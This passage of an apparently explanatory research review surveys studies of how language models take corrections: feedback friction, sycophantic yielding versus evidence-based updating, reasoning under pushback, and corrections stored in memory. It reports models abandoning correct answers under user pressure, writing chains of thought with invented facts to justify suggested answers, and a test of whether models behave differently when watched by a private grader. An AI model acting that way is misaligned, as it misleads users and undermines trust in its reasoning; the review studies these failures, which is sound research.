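The averages that Tie and colleagues report somewhat overstate the benefit of self-correction. For most question sets, their average matches the individual results only if Reflexion without tools, the worst method, is left out. With it included, the methods gained on average about 11 points on GPQA and 3 on a set of harder mathematics questions, and lost 1 or 2 on grade-school arithmetic and on everyday knowledge.

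Tie and colleagues conclude that extra rounds of correction add little to reasoning models and take a lot of time, but their evidence that the gains are small is mixed. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy changed little, but it is a general-purpose model that they class as a reasoning model because its training borrowed from DeepSeek-R1. QwQ, which is more clearly a reasoning model, improved on most of the question sets. The results from Wan and colleagues support the conclusion better.

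### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

If unreliable feedback is what keeps models from correcting their errors, good feedback should let them do so. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested this by giving models feedback from another model that had the answer key. The models receiving feedback included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and several versions of Meta's Llama.

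Each solver attempted a question. If its answer was wrong, the feedback model received the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution, then explained the error without revealing the answer. Software masked the answer in case it slipped through. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. The process stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the solver could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. This fixed *b* at zero, which meant accuracy could not fall.

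The solvers' accuracy rose with feedback but then levelled off. The researchers compared each solver with a ceiling, the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of all the sound feedback. For example, if a solver still has 20% of the problems wrong at the end, and the feedback was faulty on a quarter of those, it could have solved the other 15% of all problems. Its ceiling is therefore 95%, 15 points above its actual accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the best solvers stayed 15 to 25 points below their ceiling. The researchers called this resistance to feedback "feedback friction".

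OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and classified the reasons problems remained unsolved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on each question set to not taking in sound feedback, including all of those on AIME. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of 15 to 25 percentage points is only about five to seven problems.

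When asked whether they understood the feedback and would update their view, the solvers answered yes more than 95% of the time, but then gave wrong answers again.

The researchers looked into several possible causes and found little support for these:

- Familiarity: Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, judging by how many people had viewed their Wikipedia pages.
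- Length of the calculation: one Llama model improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- Unusually stubborn questions: three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Only 0.7% to 36% of the questions that any of them got wrong defeated all three.

Making the solver's answers more random barely helped. Discarding answers it had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short. It is odd that solvers needed this help on multiple-choice questions. On a four-option question, a solver that picks a new option each time it is told it is wrong will reach the right answer by the fourth attempt, even if it understands nothing else in the feedback.

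Overconfidence was the best remaining candidate to explain why solvers resist feedback, but the evidence depends on how confidence is measured. Solvers that gave nearly the same answer in 50 samples hardly improved, whereas those with more varied answers repaired 40% to 80% of their errors. However, the researchers drew those samples after the solver had seen the feedback. A solver that sticks to one wrong answer will produce 50 similar samples, so the measure partly captures the resistance it is supposed to explain. With a different measure of confidence, the relationship was weak or erratic.

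Some of the resistance may also have been justified. One published example is a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. The solver chose wheat because of Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. It kept that answer after receiving feedback that wheat was wrong and a hint pointing to another cereal. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may well be wrong. An experiment that counts every refusal to change an answer as a failure can't reveal much about how a model should treat wrong feedback, which is a separate problem.

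### Complete and exact error reports

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out faulty feedback by choosing writing tasks that a simple program can check. Some tasks set an exact word count and listed phrases that the text had to contain. Others required particular words in particular positions. The rest set a number of sentences and either forbade certain words or limited sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words the model had to add or delete.

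They tested 19 models on 480 cases of each sort, allowing up to eight revisions. These are some of the results, as the percentage of cases in which the model met every requirement:

| Model | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
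| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat several much newer and larger models at revising drafts to an exact length, and its lead didn't come from better first drafts. When Jiang and colleagues had it revise drafts written by Qwen3 14B, it succeeded in 84.6% of cases, while Qwen3 14B succeeded in 15.8%. In six such comparisons on shared drafts, Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points.

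The weaker models tended to fail in different ways. Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and varied the number of words the models had to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program requested ten fewer words or twenty more. Larger Qwen models weren't consistently closer to the requested change than smaller ones.

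In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, the model also produced a draft identical to an earlier one. A model that had repeated itself often by the fourth revision was much less likely to succeed later. The earlier drafts in the conversation seemed to be part of the problem, so Jiang and colleagues deleted everything except the current draft and its error report from runs that had got stuck. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of breaking out of the repetition on the next try rose by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. For GLM-4 9B, the corresponding gains were 49 and 5 points. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

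### Does success with word counts carry over to reasoning?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that a current model can act on exact feedback almost every time. Their scores include first drafts that already met every requirement, so part of their success may not come from revision. Still, a model could not score 99% if it regularly ignored the error reports.

The Johns Hopkins solvers had a harder task. Feedback that a text is four words too long almost fully specifies the fix. A hint that a proof mishandles one case shows the solver where to look, but the solver still has to find the right argument and may be unable to. It can therefore accept the hint completely and remain wrong. When o4-mini sorted the failures, it could easily have counted some of these cases as resistance.

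A model also has little reason to doubt a program that counts its words, but it may have good reason to believe its own answer to a question about history or physics. If overconfidence causes feedback friction, word-count tasks would hardly reveal it. Near-perfect scores on these tasks are good evidence that the strongest models can follow corrections, but weak evidence that they will follow corrections that contradict what they believe.

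The failures are more likely than the successes to generalize to other tasks. A model that can't delete four words in response to a program's feedback will probably struggle to use vaguer advice on a harder problem. Several 2026 models also scored poorly, which suggests that general progress hasn't automatically brought the ability to use feedback.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to repeating the Johns Hopkins study with 2026 models, but it does not settle the question about reasoning. A proper repeat would need harder problems than the 2024 AIME. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, even o3-mini solved 80% of those problems on its first attempt, leaving only six that feedback could help it solve.

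### What users' feedback adds

Ordinary users have neither an answer key nor a program that lists every error. Their feedback may still help a model that could have found the mistake by itself, or it may add nothing. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured the difference by having models revise the same flawed answers with and without feedback.

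The researchers began with 500 difficult requests and good answers to them by OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways. For example, it might shorten a database command that deletes inactive users so that it deletes every user. Gemini also wrote a remark that a user might make about the error. For a more realistic test, the researchers extracted complaints from 1,000 real conversations. They tried to keep only complaints that would apply to anybody with the same question, which excludes a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions being vegan.

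These are the shares of errors that the models fixed, according to a stronger model that checked the revisions:

| Reviser | Errors | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | from real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | from real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and it helped the smaller model more. Gemini 3 Flash found most of the planted errors unaided, but it had planted them itself, and the rest of each answer was still sound. It would probably do worse with unintended mistakes of its own that run through a whole argument. The checking model's verdicts agreed well with human annotators' verdicts on planted errors, but only slightly better than chance on real conversations, so the figures for real conversations are less certain.

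These figures are the repair rates in the revision formula. Every answer contained an error or had drawn a complaint, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same models would make a good answer worse. A repair within one conversation also doesn't mean the model will get the next user's question right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined why earlier research had found user feedback of little use. That research typically had a model compare revisions made with and without feedback and pick the better one. They repeated this comparison on Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In the planted-error cases, the judge chose the revision without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

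The judge might have had good reasons for its choice when both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge picked the repaired answer in just 54.6% of such cases with planted errors. It picked the repaired answer in 34% of such cases from real conversations, although the doubts about the checking model apply here too.

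The judge may miss these repairs for the same reason the reviser needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted error. Gemini picked the repaired version 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A developer who uses a model to decide which user corrections are worth learning from is therefore more likely to discard those that provide something the model couldn't have worked out alone.

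## Can a model accept right corrections and refuse wrong ones?

A model should change its answer when the evidence against it outweighs its reasons for giving it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact. Suppose the right dose must be either 300 mg or 660 mg, the model is 90% sure of 300 mg, and a source with reliability *r* says 660 mg. Reliability here means the chance that the source names the right dose, whichever dose that is. If the source's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the probability that 300 mg is right becomes:

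0.9(1 − *r*) / (0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r*)

If the source is 70% reliable, the probability that the model's original answer is right is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, so the model should keep it. If the source is 95% reliable, the probability is 0.045/0.14, or 32%, so the model should switch. With two possible answers, the model should switch when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence.

Several weak sources can provide as much evidence as a strong one, but only if they are independent. The probability of 300 mg falls to 41% if three people, each 70% reliable, independently say 660 mg, but stays at 79% if one such person says it three times.

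Even "Are you sure?" can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If users ask it about 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model that was 90% confident should lower its confidence to 75%. That is a reason to check the calculation again but not to change the answer.

In a real conversation, the model usually lacks information about how reliable the user is, and its confidence in its own answer may be misplaced. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging changes of answer, not as a description of how models make them.

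### Two rates

Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers that a model gives up after an objection without evidence. Evidence-based updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when given good evidence. These resemble the breakage and repair rates in the revision formula, except that each is measured after a different kind of message. Neither rate means much without the other, because both rise with a model's general willingness to change its answers.

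Early research mostly reported models accepting wrong corrections. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy across AI assistants and linked it to training on human preferences. People tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so this training can reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment, also in 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers and found that the models often abandoned correct ones, and that the wording of the challenge mattered. Lee (2026) points out in *Room to Reconsider* that such studies rarely counted the wrong answers that models corrected under the same pressure.

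### Training a model to resist pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four small open models. They used four sets of questions, on common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and algebra. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. In another version, the user presented the content of the note as a personal opinion. These are the average rates before any extra training, in percent:

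| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones with the evidence in front of them.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also reduced updating on at least one version of the evidence, though sometimes by only a point or two. In the remaining four of the 16 combinations, all with Qwen3-8B, the model yielded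 more after training.

The largest loss was for Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, the set of true-or-false claims. Yielding fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 with the user's version. On similar questions before training, the model had yielded 91% of the time and updated 80% with the note. If it started from about the same rates here, after training it still yielded in more than half of cases but updated with the note in only about a quarter.

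Some of the lost updating may not have been worth much. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question has only one alternative, so a model that changes its answer whenever anyone replies will correct all its mistakes without reading the evidence. Training it out of this habit would lower the rates at which it accepts both right and wrong corrections.

### Do models defer to users or to any claim?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy depends much on the user. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. They attributed the claim to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook or several sources that agreed, or had it come from a lookup tool.

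The models followed the user more often than they followed the friend, but they followed credible sources far more often than either. They were also more likely to follow a source when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This roughly matches Bayes' rule, although the models gave the user's unsupported opinion too much weight.

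In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the models had first answered wrongly, and the user or a credible source now suggested the right answer. Across all the questions, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. A test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus 5, but Opus 5 also resisted the credible source, and it distinguished less between the source and the user.

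This doesn't prove that Opus 5 was wrong to resist. The averages combine good and bad suggestions, so a figure of 27% could in principle mean that it accepted 54% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Also, many of the credible sources appeared only in the user's message, in sentences such as "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is" followed by an option, and a model can't check that the professor exists. In a related test, a user reporting a tool's result swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did, so a user could easily sway them with an invented result.

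Shapira and colleagues found a similar side effect when they added system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) warning against excessive agreement with the user. Models became less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow other sources, which the prompts didn't mention. Among the four commercial models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

### The private-grader test

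A model might also agree with users to please them, without treating their claims as evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions. The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also tested whether the models could act on this information, using a game in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response.

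The result is evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to whoever is watching. But it doesn't rule out training on human approval as a cause. If that training taught a model to give users' claims too much weight, the model could keep doing so when no user is there to approve.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If yielding and useful updating depend on the same parts of a model, removing the parts that support one should damage the other. Shapira and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They worked with the models' weights, another name for parameters:

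1. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given up a right answer because of a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt.
2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become if the weight were zero. The estimate is −*w* × (slope of the loss), where *w* is the weight and the loss is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. If *w* is 0.4 and the slope is −0.05, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.02.
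3. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user remark, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models' general abilities changed little.

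Both models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when the source was right, although the selection had used no examples of such sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability. In Llama, the shift towards a user's wrong answer shrank by 35%, and the shift towards a reliable source's right answer shrank by 53%. In Qwen, the figures were 42% and 25%. By this measure, the operation did more harm than good in Llama and the reverse in Qwen.

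The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%, so the overlap doesn't just come from weights that help with any factual question. But when the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen were the same. The two behaviours share some weights, but also depend on many different ones.

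Ma and colleagues also found a large overlap when they studied whole neurons instead of single weights. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding on the misconception questions, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 most involved in updating. They compared this overlap with chance but not with a task such as factual recall, so some of the shared neurons may help the model choose answers in general.

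### What counts as a good update?

The two studies disagree about what makes an update good. Ma and colleagues count an update as a success only if the final answer is right, while Shapira and colleagues judge it by the evidence available at the time, which matches the definition of a warranted update.

If the user misreads the chart and reports the child's weight as 44 kg, a model that switches to 660 mg has made a mistake by the first standard and a reasonable decision by the second. The second standard is a fairer way to judge the model, which couldn't have seen the chart, but the first matters more for the child who receives the dose.

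Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by always supplying evidence that supports the right answer, but a model that accepts every reference note would then get a perfect updating score. Shapira and colleagues use credible sources that are wrong every time in the first experiments and half the time in the later comparison, so a description such as "correct 90% of the time" doesn't match their actual accuracy.

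A test could largely reconcile the two standards by using sources that are as reliable as the model is told they are. Over 1,000 questions, a source described as 90% reliable would be right about 900 times, and a model that weighed it correctly would also end up with more right answers. The test would need to estimate the model's confidence in each first answer, since the same source should change an unsure model's answer but not a confident one's.

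### Room to reason

Shapira and colleagues asked the models to return only the letter of an option, which left no room for reasoning in the reply. Lee's experiments suggest that this matters. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how many tokens the model could write before its final answer:

| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
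|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

With the longer limit, the models corrected far more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make pushback look harmful when it would have improved accuracy overall.

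It is less clear whether the pushback caused the improvement. Lee took each model's first answer before it had written any reasoning, so the reply to the challenge was its first chance to work through the question. Asking the model to think for 1,024 tokens, without suggesting any disagreement, might have worked as well or better. The models also still abandoned some correct answers. With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

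*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought. Each prompt suggested a wrong option, either as the user's opinion or as a professor's. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, reasoning reduced how often it adopted the user's option from 38.3% to 8.2%, and the professor's from 83.9% to 20.7%. Reasoning also helped four of the other five models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's wrong option 17.2% of the time with reasoning and 8.1% without. The models are now old, and the newest is o3-mini.

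Reasoning also made some of the remaining sycophancy harder to see. In the three open models, Feng and colleagues found chains of thought that supported the suggested answer with calculation errors or invented facts. More often, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model abruptly switched to the suggested answer in its conclusion. Even when reasoning helped a model resist the suggestion, the chain of thought usually didn't mention it.

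Feng and colleagues describe the bad arguments as deceptive justifications, but, as in hint tests, the model may have followed some of them. The researchers tracked which answer the models' activations favoured during the reasoning. When the reasoning had introduced the sycophancy, the activations favoured the original answer at first and moved towards the suggested one along the way. In those cases, the model doesn't seem to have settled on the user's answer first and then written a defence of it.

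### Defending a student's correct work

Current models have also faced pushback on problems whose answers they can check. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, frameworks of straight bars like those in bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problems itself. It then saw a correct solution from a student, who insisted that it was wrong, cited friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key, and demanded to know where the mistake was. These are some of the results:

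| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. A model's skill at solving the problems was a poor predictor of its rejection rate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more problems than Gemini 4 Argon but rejected far more correct solutions.

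The student's complaint is some evidence of an error, since professors and answer keys are usually right. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 90% sure of the solution should give way to a conflicting answer key that is 95% reliable. But the model can check every step, and if that makes it 99.9% sure, it should still be about 98% sure after learning that the key disagrees. A model that rejects the solution has therefore failed to check it properly or to trust the check.

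The models may have rejected some correct work for reasons other than pressure. Apostolakis and colleagues never had a student ask neutrally about correct work, so they can't tell how often the models would have found fault with it without pressure. They did ask neutrally about flawed work, and every model identified the faulty step in at least 90% of cases. The errors were nearly always in the first or second step, which made them easier to locate.

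In Shapira and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5 followed credible sources 98% of the time on multiple-choice questions. It did much better on the truss problems, where it confirmed 80% of the correct solutions even though a professor and an answer key disagreed with them. The two tests differ in many ways, including that on the truss problems the model had a full solution to check and could reason before it replied.

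### Has any method improved both rates?

A model can do both, though not reliably. Ma and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of examples, some that rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure and others that rewarded correcting a wrong one when given evidence. With DPO, this reduced yielding and increased updating on both versions of the evidence in nine of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3.1 on the true-or-false claims, training against pressure alone had greatly reduced updating. With the mixture, yielding fell by 26.4 points, most of the reduction achieved by training against pressure alone, while updating rose by 0.9 points with the note and 9.7 with the user's version.

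Ma and colleagues rightly stress the cases where the mixture failed. After the mixed training, Llama-3.1 yielded to pressure 11.1 points more often on algebra. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, yielded more on three of the four question sets. However, when the researchers trained models only to imitate the preferred responses, without showing them the rejected ones, Qwen3-8B improved on both rates on three sets. Imitation succeeded in nine of the 16 combinations overall, as the mixture had, but not in the same nine.

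Other methods have weaker support. Ma and colleagues tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They calculated one pattern for yielding and one for updating, then removed the part the two had in common. On the misconception questions, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from five to ten out of 36. The test had only about 120 questions, so the effects were tiny in absolute terms. In one of the best results, Gemma-3 yielded 10.3 percentage points less often, a difference of four answers.

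Lee's steering could completely stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, but it also cut the model's correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. He ran that test without letting the model reason before its final answer. In his other experiments, activations that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would abandon a right one, but only when its replies were cut short. If larger models behave the same way, some of the conflict between correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones comes from asking a model to reconsider without giving it enough room to reason.

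Many apparent successes, including consistency training, don't settle whether a model can do both, because researchers measured only how often it accepted right corrections or only how often it refused wrong ones. Feng and colleagues likewise measured only whether models adopted wrong suggestions. The mixed training result is better evidence because researchers measured both rates, but they tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters and never included misleading evidence.

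## Do corrections last?

A model may accept a correction today and make the same mistake tomorrow. Whether the correction lasts depends on where the system keeps it. It can stay in the conversation, which the model rereads before each reply, or an assistant with a memory can save it and add it to later prompts. Developers can also edit the model's weights so that it gives the new answer without the correction in its prompt, or combine the correction with feedback from many other users in the next round of training. Changes to the weights affect everyone who uses the model, while a conversation or a personal memory usually affects one user.

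### In the conversation

A mistake stays in a conversation after it is corrected. Suppose a user asks for a child's dose, gives the rate as 15 mg per kilogram and the weight as 44, and only later mentions that the weight is in pounds. If the model has already assumed kilograms and answered 660 mg, its next input will contain that wrong answer as well as the correction.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising into pieces, then tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their whole-instruction performance, so the splitting itself did little harm. The models could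 try several times, because only a correct answer ended a conversation early.

The models' best runs got somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. Repeating all the information at the end helped only partly, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start.

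Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and Qwen3-14B, the worst of the five, lost 22.4.

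To test whether the models' own earlier replies caused their failures, Li and colleagues replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong score, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some of these changes probably came from ordinary variation between runs. Replacing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks, where earlier replies may contain useful work.

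Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misunderstand what the user wants, rather than because they lack ability. Models do well when they receive the whole request in one message, which fits that explanation. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise the user's requests, then starting a new chat from the summary so that the mistaken answers are left behind. The user should check the summary, since it could repeat a wrong assumption.

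These tests mostly add missing information and don't contradict anything the user said earlier. Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause larger drops.

### In a stored memory

TeachMe, the Allen Institute system from 2022, saved users' corrections for later questions without retraining the model. In an example from Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, the system answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper, and the system then bases its answer on the premise that magnets attract copper. When the user marks that premise as false, the system changes its answer. It saves both corrections, so when someone later asks about a copper pan, it can retrieve the second one and answer correctly.

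For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences from its memory that share words with the question. It gives them to the model as context and tries to build an argument starting from each one. The model can still reject an argument if it doesn't rate the premises as true.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied a key fact whenever the system got a practice question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set of science questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. They then had eight colleagues each correct the system on five questions, which took about 19 minutes. On 26 hidden questions that relied on the same five facts, accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had picked facts the system struggled with, so the larger gain isn't typical.

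Across the eight users, the corrections changed 41 answers to hidden questions from wrong to right, but they also changed seven from right to wrong. For example, the system had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe water. After it retrieved a user's remark that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, it changed its answer to penguins. Poor retrieval was also the main reason that corrections failed to help. In 27 of 50 failures from the simulated test, the right fact was in memory but the search didn't find it.

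Modern assistants can fail to follow a correction even when they have it in front of them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected one user's corrections to coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with tools. They then checked whether six models respected the same preferences in 19 held-out tasks, for instance by cleaning up temporary files:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
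|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules written out in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules with a stated scope and, where possible, adds an automatic check on the agent's work. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0 and in 39.2% with TellOnce. The results cover only preferences about how to work, so they don't show whether an agent can draw conclusions from a corrected fact.

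An assistant also has to decide how widely a correction applies. *Decision Context* (2026) notes that corrections often come with conditions, and that it may be unclear whether a mistake in one case matters in others. Suppose a user says that the weights on one clinic's charts are in pounds, and the assistant saves only "weights are in pounds". At a clinic that uses kilograms, it would read a 20 kg child's weight as 20 pounds, or about 9 kg, and recommend 136 mg instead of 300 mg.

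*COUNTERMEM* (2026) addresses this by storing the conditions under which each correction applies. Its success rate was 67.4% in the original environment and 52.6% in a new one. When a task looked familiar but the old correction was wrong, it used its memory harmfully 11.8% of the time, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank, another memory system. Even harmless feedback can produce a bad note. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for blunt criticism of their arguments. The model saved a note that later led it to mark down a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks.

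A repair may also fail when the same task comes up again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) retested agents on tasks where they had failed and then repaired the failure. For an agent with a method for saving lessons, 76.9% of repairs still worked at the second encounter and 67.3% at the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the basic agent. The agents made these repairs themselves, but a user's correction could fail in the same way.

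A note can also last too long. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 bad recommendations by the best memory agent on that task and attributed 16 to outdated information that the agent had failed to drop. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still recommended a historical biography.

Notes can also preserve claims that an agent should have questioned. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user make a claim in one chat and ask neutral questions in a new one. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept, which could explain some of the difference. But when the researchers firmly told an agent not to save such claims, this rate fell to the level of runs without a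 saved note, so the notes themselves probably matter. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

Newer models generally did better. In one of the two agent programs tested, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol failed 15.2% of the time. Undoing a saved claim was harder. Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced the failure rate only from 36.3% to 30.3% with the model used for that test.

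### In the weights

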